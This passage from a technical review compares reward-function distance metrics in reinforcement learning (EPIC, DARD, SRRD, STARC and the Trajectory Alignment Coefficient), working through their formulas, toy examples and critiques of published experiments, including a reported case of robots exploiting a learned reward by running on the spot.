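DARD also works badly when all nearby steps have almost the same reward, because subtracting the local averages then leaves mostly the network's errors. In PointMaze, the regression reward had DARD distances of 0.195 and 0.480 under random and expert coverage, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. Making each time step five times as long lowered the DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048. The impossible steps that EPIC counts do little harm in this maze, because the true reward doesn't depend on the next state and learned rewards tend to ignore it too. Which metric is more accurate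 depends on the environment, although Yu and colleagues call DARD the more accurate one.

### Samples with most transitions missing

So far we have assumed that the researcher can evaluate both rewards on any step. Sometimes the researcher has only a list of recorded transitions with their rewards. If the agent moves between neighbouring squares on a 10 × 10 grid, the list can contain at most 400 different transitions, out of 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos call this low coverage "transition sparsity" in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

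Missing transitions make EPIC less accurate because its usual approximation of an average adds up only the known rewards but divides by the full number of transitions, including the missing ones. If two of the eight transitions out of a state have known rewards, the calculation removes only a quarter of that state's potential.

The paper demonstrates this with eight states and one action. Every reward is 1 plus random shaping, so a given transition should have the same canonical reward in every simulation. Over 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of EPIC's canonical reward was 0 with every transition present, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77 per cent missing. DARD was more stable because it needs fewer transitions, but its last term may still need some that are missing. DARD also uses only nearby states, so local differences between the two samples can have a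 large effect.

The paper reports that a simple change, dividing by the number of rewards actually found, generally makes all three metrics more accurate when data are sparse.

### SRRD's formula

The paper's own metric, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), uses eight terms instead of four:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ E[R(s′, A, S₁)] − E[R(s, A, S₂)] − γ E[R(S₃, A, S₄)] + γ² E[R(S₁, A, S₅)] − γ E[R(S₂, A, S₆)] + γ E[R(S₃, A, S₆)] − γ² E[R(S₄, A, S₅)].

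| Symbol | States it covers |
|---|---|
| S₁ | States that follow s′ |
| S₂ | States that follow s, except those that end the episode |
| S₃ | All starting states in the sample |
| S₄ | States that follow S₃ |
| S₅ | States that follow S₁ |
| S₆ | States that follow S₂ |

The formula first combines DARD's local averages with an EPIC-style average over the whole sample, which gives four terms. In these terms alone, the potentials of S₁ to S₄ don't cancel. Each of the other four terms cancels one of them, and the potentials of S₅ and S₆ that these terms introduce cancel each other.

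The first six terms use transitions that the agent could have made, so the sample is likely to contain them. The last two may need transitions that the sample lacks, but some will usually be available because S₄ includes every state in S₁ and S₃ includes every state in S₂. The last two terms can also include impossible transitions, such as the robot's jump from the shed to the charger.

The paper supports SRRD with a bound on the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the relative error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. This ranking is weaker evidence for SRRD than it looks, because the remaining shaping has the same worst-case limit, 2M, for all three metrics. The proof divides that limit by Z times the number of terms still in the formula, so a formula with more terms automatically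 gets a smaller bound. The paper acknowledges that the order may not hold in practice.

### Tests of SRRD

The first experiments compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself, so the correct distance was always zero. They used a 20 × 20 grid and a simplified Bouncing Balls, with 1 to 2,000 episodes of data and results averaged over 200 trials. SRRD needed the least data to approach zero, and DARD generally came next. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, coverage stayed below 10 per cent however many episodes it ran, and EPIC did little better than a plain Pearson distance.

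These experiments can't show whether SRRD can distinguish rewards that really differ, since a metric that always returned zero would get a perfect score. A second set of experiments tested this. The authors created groups of agents with different behaviour, or took them from existing data, and obtained several rewards for each. They labelled some of the rewards by agent or group, then used the labels of the nearest neighbours to identify where each remaining reward came from. The data came from seven sources, including StarCraft II, robot demonstrations and hospital records. The table gives the average reported accuracy across these sources.

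| Source of the rewards | Plain Pearson | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand or taken from the task | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 63.9% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| AIRL | 71.3% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Preferential trajectory IRL | 69.9% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 76.0% |

SRRD improved accuracy consistently but modestly. It had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of data and reward type. Its average advantage over the better of EPIC and DARD was about 5 percentage points for the hand-written and task rewards, some of which had added shaping, and about 3 points for each kind of learned reward.

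An appendix reports a less encouraging result. It compares two shaped samples of one AIRL reward on a 15 × 15 grid. The SRRD distance between them was 0.56 to 0.64, depending on the policy that collected the samples, and the EPIC and DARD distances were 0.63 to 0.70. Even with every feasible transition included, the SRRD distance was about 0.58. The paper uses 0.58 as the benchmark for judging the sampling policies, but the correct distance between two shaped copies of a reward is zero. SRRD did better than EPIC and DARD in this test, but it still placed equivalent rewards nearly as far apart as unrelated ones.

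Adding random noise of up to five times the largest reward removed SRRD's advantage, and all the metrics then did about as badly as plain Pearson distance. Filling in missing rewards by regression improved the results when rewards were simple polynomials of the state and action, but generally made them worse when rewards were random or sinusoidal. Regression also brings back the problem DARD was meant to solve, because the filled-in values are guesses about steps outside the training data.

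### The cost of each metric

EPIC can calculate its average over the whole sample once and reuse it, but DARD and SRRD need new averages over pairs of states for each transition. With 100 transitions and 100 sampled state-action pairs, EPIC needs on the order of 10,000 reward evaluations, and DARD and SRRD on the order of a million.

STARC metrics can instead remove shaping with a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state under some fixed policy. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating it can take about as much work as learning a policy, which comparing rewards directly is supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues say their metrics take little computation. These assessments differ partly because the work depends on the setting. A value function is easy to calculate for a small grid, but a large environment requires training a neural network on the fixed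 policy's experience. SRRD needs no such training, which is an advantage when only recorded transitions are available.

### One environment at a time

A distance that depends on an environment's transitions applies only to that environment. Suppose someone builds a ramp so that walking from the charger now leads back to the bank. The learned reward that gives 4 for this step had a DARD distance of zero before the change. An agent that always takes the best action under this reward will keep leaving the charger to collect the 4, and risks ending up in the shed each time it crosses back. From the bank, its expected true reward is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for an agent that stays at the charger. Anyone who had checked the EPIC distance, which is 0.54, would have been warned of this.

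DARD doesn't remove every irrelevant difference within one environment either. Skalse and colleagues note that, like EPIC, it doesn't remove S′-redistribution. The robot's charger reward and the flat reward for crossing the bridge are 0.30 apart under DARD and 0.52 apart under EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD for physical systems whose transitions are unlikely to change much between testing and use. Researchers who can predict the likely changes can recalculate DARD with a transition model for each one. If the model included the ramp, DARD would detect the wrong reward for leaving the charger. EPIC covers more of the changes that nobody has predicted, but its distance is only as reliable as the learned reward's values on transitions that have never happened.

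## STARC: reward distance and worst-case regret in random environments

The raw L2 distance can be large between a reward and a multiple of itself, and small between a tiny reward and its negative. Skalse and colleagues start from these two failures and propose a family of distances called STARC (STAndardised Reward Comparison). EPIC and DARD avoid both failures but still assign a nonzero distance to rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

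### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A STARC metric applies to one environment, with its own transitions and discount factor. The first step gives all rewards that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution the same canonical form. A simple method, value-adjusted levelling (VAL), uses

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

S′ is a next state drawn from the environment's transition probabilities. V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s under some fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. The V terms remove shaping. A potential Φ adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward, but it also lowers V(s) by Φ(s) and V(S′) by Φ(S′), so the changes cancel. The result measures how much better an action is than the fixed policy's average in that state.

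The second step divides each canonical reward by its size, such as its L2 length, so scale no longer matters. The third step measures the distance between the two scaled rewards. If both steps use L2, the distance ranges from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart.

In the example of the robot on the river bank, the charger has a value of 2 under a random policy, the shed 0 and the bank 0.4. Crossing the bridge is worth 0.8, so its canonical reward is 0.4. Walking gets −0.4 and every other action gets 0. The reward for arriving at the charger, the flat reward of 0.8 for crossing and the logarithm of the robot's softmax policy all have this canonical form, so the STARC distance between any two of them is zero. By contrast, the distance between the flat reward and the charger reward is 0.52 under EPIC and 0.30 under DARD.

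The robot's canonical rewards have three free numbers, one for each state, because the values of the two actions must average zero. Its policy also has three free numbers. VAL therefore keeps exactly the information that perfect observation of a softmax robot would reveal. The second step discards the scale.

A researcher can use VAL without knowing the transition probabilities, as long as they can sample transitions and estimate V. Skalse and colleagues add that V could come from a different environment. VAL then still handles shaping correctly, but not redistribution. Suppose V comes from a simulator in which the bridge always holds. The charger reward then has a canonical value of 0.3 for crossing and −0.5 for walking, while the flat reward keeps its 0.4 and −0.4, so the two equivalent rewards are 0.24 apart.

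Another method picks the reward with the smallest L2 norm from each set of equivalent rewards. It gives tighter guarantees, but according to the paper it requires a prohibitive amount of computation, and the experiments don't include it.

### Scores for the three estimates

The three-action problem with true rewards (1, 0, −1) has only one state, so VAL with a random policy just subtracts the mean. This makes estimate A, which adds 5 to every reward, identical to the truth. Normalisation does the same for estimate B, which triples every reward. Estimate C, (0.4, 0.5, −1), becomes (0.43, 0.53, −0.97) after the subtraction and is then scaled to unit length. The final L2 distances of A, B and C from the truth are 0, 0 and 0.58.

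B's score of 0 correctly describes how it ranks policies. But a softmax agent acts differently under B, because its choices depend on the scale of the rewards relative to β, and normalisation removes that scale. Predicting the agent's choices therefore requires knowing the scale as well as having a low STARC distance.

The same gap appears when the robot's bridge decays. The charger reward and the flat reward both still favour crossing, so their STARC distance is still zero when recalculated for the decayed bridge. However, a softmax robot would cross less often under the charger reward.

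### Worst-case regret

So far, regret has meant the loss from acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Skalse and colleagues define it more broadly, to include the loss from moving from any policy π₁ to any policy π₂ whose return under the learned reward is at least as high. The worst-case regret is the largest drop in true return, J(π₁) − J(π₂), that such a move can cause, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest achievable true returns. This definition covers agents whose training stops before they reach an optimal policy.

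Under estimate C, an agent that always takes the first action has an estimated reward of 0.4. It can switch to taking the second action 93 per cent of the time and the third 7 per cent without changing its estimated reward, but its true reward falls from 1 to −0.07. Dividing this drop by 2, the range of the true rewards, gives a worst-case regret of 0.53.

| Estimate | STARC distance, L2 | Worst-case regret | Regret when the agent takes the best-looking action, as a share of the range |
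|---|---|---|---|
| A: (6, 5, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (3, 0, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: (0.4, 0.5, −1) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| (−1, 0, 1) | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate (1, −1, 0) shows how much the definition matters. An agent that fully optimises it takes the best action and loses nothing. But the estimate gives the same value to a coin flip over the first two actions and to always taking the third. Their true expected rewards are 0.5 and −1, and a partly trained agent could move from the first policy to the second. STARC puts this estimate further from the truth than C, which is appropriate for worst-case regret but not for an agent that always finds the optimum.

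### Soundness and completeness

A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that worst-case regret is at most U times the distance, so a small distance guarantees a small loss. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that worst-case regret is at least L times the distance, so a large distance means that some possible move would cause a large loss. (The full definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if all policies are equally good under each of them.) Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete in any environment with finitely many states and actions. In the table, worst-case regret is between 0.50 and 0.93 times the distance whenever the distance is above zero.

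The proof of soundness is easiest to follow for a version that divides each canonical reward by the range of returns it allows and then takes the largest remaining difference, d, between the two rewards. If two rewards never differ by more than d per step, a policy's returns under them differ by at most d/(1 − γ). When π₂ has a higher return than π₁ under the learned reward, that return may be too high for π₂ and too low for π₁, each by up to d/(1 − γ). Switching from π₁ to π₂ can therefore lower the true return by at most 2d/(1 − γ), which is also the limit on worst-case regret. For C, this limit is 0.71, and the actual worst-case regret is 0.53.

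The proof of completeness is geometric. A policy's return is the sum of each transition's reward multiplied by how often the policy makes that transition, with later steps discounted. These discounted frequencies can be treated as the policy's coordinates in a space where each reward function defines a direction of increasing return. If the learned and true rewards point in different directions, there is a path along which the learned return stays constant while the true return changes. The set of achievable policies has some width in every relevant direction, so it contains two policies at different points on such a path. The true loss increases with the angle between the rewards.

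Any two distances that are sound and complete agree up to constant factors, because each lies within fixed multiples of the same worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no one should expect to improve substantially on STARC metrics, and call their result "essentially a complete answer" to the problem of measuring reward distance.

But the constants U and L depend on the environment. If U is 100 times L, a distance of 0.01 in one case may come with more regret than a distance of 0.5 in another. Which of two estimates is closer to the truth can also depend on the STARC metric used. The result applies only to this strict kind of regret, and the paper suggests that a weaker criterion might allow more permissive metrics.

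### Correlation with regret in 192 random environments

The main experiment measures how well these distances track regret in 192 randomly generated environments, each with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. An action typically leads to one of about five states. Each reward function assigns a random number to every combination of state, action and next state, and the program often then scales the function randomly, adds a constant or applies potential shaping.

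Two random rewards are almost always unrelated, so comparing only random pairs would give few small distances to test. The researchers therefore generated 16 pairs of rewards for each environment, moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps, and compared the first reward with the reward at each step. This gave 49,152 comparisons, although those from the same pair are far from independent.

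They made pseudometrics by combining different methods for the three steps, and tested 223 in total, counting regret itself. The table shows how well some of them correlate with regret. In the weighted column, both norms weight each next state by its probability, so impossible transitions don't count.

| First step | L2, all transitions equal | L2, weighted by real transitions | Best combination of norms |
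|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.861 |
| VAL without the average over next states | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

With the L2 norm, STARC has a correlation of 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Using the L1 norm, which adds up absolute differences, raises STARC's correlation to 0.873. With the same pair of norms, the VAL canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 cases.

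Skalse and colleagues call the improvement noticeable, whereas *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calls it marginal. If the figures are Pearson correlations, EPIC accounts for 61 per cent of the variation in regret and STARC for 73 per cent, which is more than marginal. But the first column gives equal weight to all next states, including the roughly five in six that the action taken can't lead to. The second column is closer to what researchers do when they compute EPIC from an agent's recorded steps, and there the gap between EPIC and STARC is 0.033, down from 0.078. With the best norms for each, DARD comes within 0.012 of STARC.

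The metric with the highest correlation, 0.876, isn't a STARC metric, because it doesn't average over next states. Weighting by real transitions probably has much of the same effect as that averaging. The random rewards also favour STARC, since they vary independently with the next state and so contain a lot of redistribution to remove. The averaging should matter less in a task such as PointMaze, where the true reward doesn't depend on the next state.

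The choice of norms affects the results more than one might expect from the uniqueness theorem. The experiment includes 36 STARC metrics, all equivalent up to constant factors, and their correlations range from 0.707 to 0.873. Fifteen of them do worse than standard EPIC. Without normalisation, VAL has a correlation of at most 0.171, partly because the experiment rescales most of its rewards at random.

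The experiment also uses a less severe measure of regret than the theorems, which concern worst-case regret. The researchers found the optimal policy for each of the two rewards, measured the loss from using it under the other reward, divided each loss by its range, and averaged the two. An estimate like (1, −1, 0) has a high worst-case regret but leads to the best action, so it lowers STARC's correlation with the measured regret. Even a perfect measure of worst-case regret would therefore not reach a correlation of 1.

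### Estimated distances in Reacher

In a continuous environment, the researcher has to estimate V and the norms from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this in Reacher, the simulated robot arm, and trained a neural network to predict V under a random policy. They compared the true reward, which penalises distance from the target and large actions, with four other reward functions.

| Reward | Correct distance | Estimated distance |
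|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | Not given | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances put the rewards in the expected order, but the estimates themselves are poor. A reward equivalent to the true one has an estimated distance of 0.90 from it, and the reward with the second target, which should be similar to the true one, is only 0.12 closer to it than a random reward is.

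The paper suggests that the estimates are too large because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase them. This doesn't explain the last row, where the estimate is too small. More likely, the errors in the separately trained value networks are largely unrelated, which makes any two rewards look less related than they are and pulls every distance towards 1.41.

This procedure's estimated distances can therefore rank rewards but can't show that one is close to the true reward. The experiment trained no policies on these rewards, so it gives no evidence about regret in Reacher. The appendix also describes a reward that matches the true one on possible transitions and is random on impossible ones. It would have tested how STARC treats impossible transitions, but the results don't include it.

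### The dispute over dynamics

*A general framework for reward function distances* had already described EPIC and DARD as ad hoc, with serious pathologies in some settings. Skalse and colleagues set out the problems in detail. Adam Gleave, who led the work on EPIC, also co-authored STARC, so the disagreement is mostly about the purpose of a reward distance.

EPIC guarantees that regret is at most a constant multiple of the distance times the size of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues extend this bound to any change of policy that doesn't lower the return under the learned reward, but prove that it fails when regret is measured as a fraction of the range of achievable true returns. That range can be tiny even when the true reward is large on individual transitions, because the large values can cancel on average and leave all policies with nearly the same return.

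Suppose the robot earns 1.01 when it crosses the bridge successfully, −3.99 when it fails and nothing otherwise. With an 80 per cent chance of success, crossing earns 0.01 on average. A second reward gives 0.99 for success and −4.01 for failure, an average of −0.01. The first reward favours crossing and the second favours walking, so the worst-case regret is 1 and the STARC distance is 2, both the highest possible. The EPIC distance is only about 0.003 when computed with equal weights on all states and actions and the robot's real transitions. Making the 0.01 smaller in both rewards brings the EPIC distance as close to zero as one likes.

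Whether a distance of 0.003 is misleading depends on how well the researcher knows the bridge. The two rewards lead to different choices only if the bridge holds between 79.8 and 80.2 per cent of the time. Above that range crossing is better under both rewards, and below it walking is. STARC's warning is right for a researcher who knows the odds exactly, but EPIC's low distance is a better description for one who expects the odds to change.

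The charger reward and the flat reward for crossing show the opposite problem. On the original bridge, they rank all policies in the same order, so worst-case regret is zero. But a flood could change the routes so that walking leads to the charger and crossing leads to the shed. The true reward would then be higher for walking, while the flat reward would still be higher for crossing, and worst-case regret would be 1.

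A distance that ignores transitions must give this pair the same score in both environments. The distance is unsound after the flood if that score is zero, and incomplete before the flood if it is positive. No such distance can be both sound and complete in every environment, so EPIC's lack of a lower bound on regret comes partly from covering environments that nobody has specified.

Skalse and colleagues reply that the dependence on transitions isn't a meaningful limitation, because a researcher can compute STARC with the transitions of whatever environment the agent will face. This works if the researcher can sample from the new environment. Someone who had computed STARC only on the original bridge would have had no warning about the flood, but could have seen one in EPIC's 0.52.

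Some of the criticism holds even by EPIC's own standard. Suppose crossing is the only action that earns anything, and one reward gives 1 for success and 0.1 for failure, while another gives 0.1 for success and 1 for failure. Both favour crossing however strong the bridge is, and they rank policies the same way in every possible environment. Yet with the same coverage as before, their EPIC distance is 0.74, slightly larger than the distance between unrelated rewards.

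DARD distance still depends on the rewards for impossible transitions, even though DARD uses the environment's transition dynamics. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, an agent moves around a loop of three states regardless of its actions. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition can have a positive DARD distance because they differ on impossible ones. DARD's canonical reward may also rank policies differently from the original reward, and applying the canonicalisation twice may give a different result from applying it once.

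### Later uses

Yu and colleagues recommend distances of this kind for offline evaluation when a data set includes the true rewards. Some researchers still choose EPIC. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used it and found that successive revisions improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's own. The correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was near zero overall, but reached up to 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. A STARC version of the test might have been more informative, but it would have needed value estimates for each robot task, and the Reacher results suggest that these could be too noisy.

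STARC has had more influence on theory. Skalse and Abate use it to measure how much error a wrong assumption about the agent can cause in an IRL estimate. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the transitions or the discount factor, the estimate can be off by at least half the maximum distance for some rewards. For the discount factor, this requires an environment in which actions affect what happens next.

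The robot example shows how a small mistake can do this. Suppose the robot slightly prefers crossing because of a small reward at the charger, and an observer thinks the bridge holds 81 per cent of the time when it really holds 80 per cent. If the observer estimates the reward as 1 for a successful crossing and −4.1 for a failed one, crossing averages 0.03 at 81 per cent, which fits the robot's behaviour. At the real 80 per cent, crossing averages −0.02, so walking is better under the estimate, and the estimate's STARC distance from the true reward is 2.

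## Trajectory rankings as a test of learned rewards in simulated robots

EPIC, DARD and STARC compare rewards on individual transitions. A simpler test is to record complete trajectories, rank them by total reward under the learned and the true reward, and compare the two rankings. A person can also supply the reference ranking, since judging which of two robots moved better is much easier than writing a reward function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this purpose. Unlike the episode return correlation that Gleave and colleagues tested, TAC uses only the order of the totals.

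### How TAC counts pairs

TAC takes the trajectories two at a time and checks whether both rankings prefer the same one. Its formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

TAC = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)].

P is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, and Q is the number they order in opposite ways. X counts pairs that tie only under the learned reward, and Y counts those that tie only in the reference ranking. Pairs that tie in both count towards none of these. The score runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a TAC of 0.6 means 80 per cent of pairs are in the right order.

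Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option drives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise, so its expected return is 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

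If the researcher had ranked only the three certain outcomes, TAC would have been a perfect 1. Their order shows that a crash is the worst outcome, but not whether its return is below −90, as it must be to rule out the gamble. The studies below rank single trajectories, so they can miss this kind of error.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes TAC. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, for infinitely long trajectories, adding a constant never changes it either, and that potential shaping leaves it unchanged for every potential if and only if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. When episodes differ in length, adding a constant can change the ranking. For example, adding 1 to every step's reward raises the total for a robot that stays up for 200 steps by 150 more than the total for one that falls after 50, which may reverse their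 order. S′-redistribution can also change the ranking of single trajectories, because it changes the reward the agent receives for a lucky or unlucky outcome.

### Four trajectories and one choice

TAC weights every pair equally, but the top of the ranking matters most when an agent optimises the reward. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) therefore uses Regret@1, which is the highest true return in the sample minus the true return of the trajectory that the learned reward ranks first. Regret@k instead subtracts the highest true return among the learned reward's top k trajectories. Unlike worst-case regret, which considers every possible policy, these measures consider only recorded trajectories.

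Suppose a simulated robot runs, walks, stumbles or falls in four recorded trajectories, with true returns of 900, 600, 200 and 50.

| Order under the learned reward | TAC | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Run, walk, stumble, fall | 1 | 0 |
| Walk, run, stumble, fall | 0.67 | 300 |
| Run, walk, fall, stumble | 0.67 | 0 |
| Run, then the other three tied | 0.71 | 0 |
| Run, fall, stumble, walk | 0 | 0 |
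| Fall, run, walk, stumble | 0 | 850 |

One swapped pair out of six gives a TAC of 0.67 wherever the swap occurs in the ranking, but only a swap at the top changes which trajectory an optimiser would pick. The row with ties has three correct pairs and three ties, so its TAC is 3/√(6 × 3), or 0.71. If all four trajectories tied, TAC would be undefined because the formula would give 0/0.

Regret@1 has the opposite weakness. It is zero for a reward that ranks falling above walking, as long as the reward ranks running first. Such a reward would mislead an agent that hasn't yet learned to run, so TAC's score of 0 is reasonable.

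### Walker, cheetah and humanoid

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports TAC for five methods that learn a reward while training a policy on it. The paper's own method, R4, learns from ratings. It takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and adjusts the reward to reduce the squared differences between ranks and ratings. RbRL also uses ratings, but fits the returns to fixed class boundaries. PEBBLE, SURF and QPA learn from pairwise comparisons. A simulated teacher with access to the true reward provided all the ratings and comparisons.

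The table shows the TAC scores for three simulated robots alongside the policies' average true return at the end of training, over five runs.

| Method | Walker walking: TAC | Return | Cheetah running: TAC | Return | Humanoid standing: TAC | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
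| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |

On the walker, TAC and return rank the five methods identically. On the humanoid, the only method that worked also has the highest TAC, and the order of the three worst hardly matters because they all failed. On the cheetah, both measures rank RbRL last, but they rank the other four in opposite orders. The returns of QPA, SURF and PEBBLE are too close to rank reliably with five runs each, but R4's return is much higher than theirs.

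The choice of trajectories probably explains much of this. Kharyal and colleagues calculated TAC on trajectories from training. If each method's score comes from its own training run, the methods were scored on different trajectories. A cheetah that slowly improves from 0 to 460 produces many trajectories of clearly different quality, which are easy to rank. R4's cheetah learned faster and finished near 750 with little variation, so more of its pairs would have had similar returns. By the end of training, the simulated teacher also put all returns from 600 to 800 in one class, so R4 wasn't trained to rank trajectories within that range. R4's TAC may therefore be low partly because it trained the cheetah well.

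The returns also depend on factors other than the learned rewards. R4 collected more of its feedback early in training and used its own method to select trajectories for rating, and both choices can affect how well the policy learns.

### TAC instead of policy performance

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses TAC to evaluate a method called EARS. A language model first proposes features that might matter, such as the number of critical cases in a pandemic. Without running the environment, EARS then makes up combinations of feature totals, collects judgments of which of two combinations is better, and fits a weight for each feature to those judgments. The tests used simulators of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each.

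They give two reasons for not testing the learned rewards by training policies on them. Training takes a lot of computation in these environments, where one episode of the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps. They also argue that TAC evaluates how a reward ranks all trajectories, whereas policy performance reflects only those ranked highest.

The argument that a full test would take too much computation is reasonable. The paper's main comparisons cover seven variants of EARS and its rivals, six true rewards and three random seeds, so a full test would need 126 policies. But the researchers had already trained policies on the true rewards to collect 500 evaluation trajectories. Training a few more on a selection of learned rewards would have shown whether a high TAC was associated with good behaviour.

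The argument about ranking all trajectories is weaker. A learned reward that ranked the worst of 500 trajectories first and ordered the rest perfectly would get only 499 of the 124,750 pairs wrong, for a TAC of 0.992. But an agent that optimised this reward would aim for the worst behaviour in the sample.

The 500 trajectories are also a narrow selection. They come from successive stages of training on the true reward, so they show the bad, middling and good behaviour that an agent goes through as it learns from that reward. An agent trained on a faulty reward may behave in ways that none of them show.

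In some of the tests, these trajectories also influenced what EARS learned. The true reward can only be calculated from real transitions, not from invented feature totals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fitted a substitute that reproduced the true ranking of the 500 trajectories as closely as possible, and used it to label the preferences that EARS learned from. They then used TAC to test the learned reward on the same 500 trajectories. The paper's main text describes these trajectories as used only for evaluation, but an appendix explains the fitting step. Reusing the trajectories makes scores such as 0.90 on one of the traffic rewards look better than they would on new trajectories.

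The tests in which a language model labelled the preferences avoid this problem. Given a realistic description of the goal, EARS had a TAC of 0.85 on one insulin reward, compared with 0.27 for a language model that wrote the reward directly. EARS did worse than this direct method on one of the traffic rewards.

Two small user studies support the idea that a higher TAC leads to better policies. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a grid world where an agent needs food and water. The practitioners picked the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time without TAC and 93 per cent with it.

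Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time for the six participants who saw TAC, and 20 per cent for the five who didn't. Both groups could see each trajectory's return, so part of the benefit may come from having a single score to improve.

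### Rank correlation and Regret@1 on the same rewards

Wang and colleagues evaluate the same learned rewards with a rank correlation, Regret@1 and the scores of policies trained on them. Their method, FOUNDER, translates an instruction such as "running like a quadruped" into a goal state and rewards the robot for getting closer to it, as measured by the predicted number of time steps remaining. They compare FOUNDER with three other methods and with a version that uses visual-style similarity to the goal state instead of time. The rank correlation applies the ordinary correlation formula to ranks, so it gives 0.8 for either single swap in the four-trajectory example.

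The table shows the results for the running cheetah. A policy score of 0 matches a random agent and 1 matches a specialised one.

| Method | Rank correlation | Regret@1 | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| GenRL | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| GenRL with time distance | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| FOUNDER without time distance | −0.05 | 1.11 | 0.21 |

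WM-CLIP has the best rank correlation but only the third-best policy. Its reward orders most trajectories well, but the trajectory it ranks first is much worse than the best one, and Regret@1 measures this gap.

This advantage doesn't hold across all seven tasks with results for both measures. Comparing each pair of methods on each task gives 70 comparisons. The method with the higher rank correlation had the better policy in 55 of them, and the method with the lower Regret@1 had the better policy in 56. Both measures can also be misleading about the same method. For a stick figure that walks, GenRL had a correlation of −0.46 and a Regret@1 of 1.19, yet its policy scored 0.83.

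Regret@1 does no better overall, possibly in part because it depends on a single trajectory. If a reward scores its top two trajectories almost equally, a small error can decide which ranks first and change the score greatly.

### Trajectories outside the sample

A researcher has to decide how many trajectories to rank and where to get them. Muslimani and colleagues tested the number in their grid world by scoring 54 reward functions on samples of different sizes. The rank correlation with scores from 1,200 trajectories averaged 0.83 for samples of 12 and 0.93 for samples of 25, so a small sample can replace a larger one from the same source. This doesn't show that the source was adequate, because the agents that produced the trajectories had all trained on the task's own performance measure. Muslimani and colleagues give better general advice, which is to collect trajectories that differ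 in kind, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

The version of FOUNDER without time distance shows why the source of the evaluation trajectories matters. When Wang and colleagues used it to train robots to run, the true return started high, then fell while the learned return kept rising. The robots had learned to make running movements on the spot, which looked like the goal. The evaluation trajectories came from test runs during this kind of training, so they could include such behaviour. The rank correlation was negative on all three running tasks.

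Suppose the learned reward in the four-trajectory example ranks all four correctly, giving a TAC of 1 and a Regret@1 of 0. Training on this reward then leads the robot to run on the spot, which has a true return of 100 but a higher learned return than any of the four. Adding this fifth trajectory lowers TAC to 0.4 and raises Regret@1 to 800. The learned reward hasn't changed, and neither measure could have detected the problem from the original sample. EPIC gave a misleading result for the Mirage reward in the same way.

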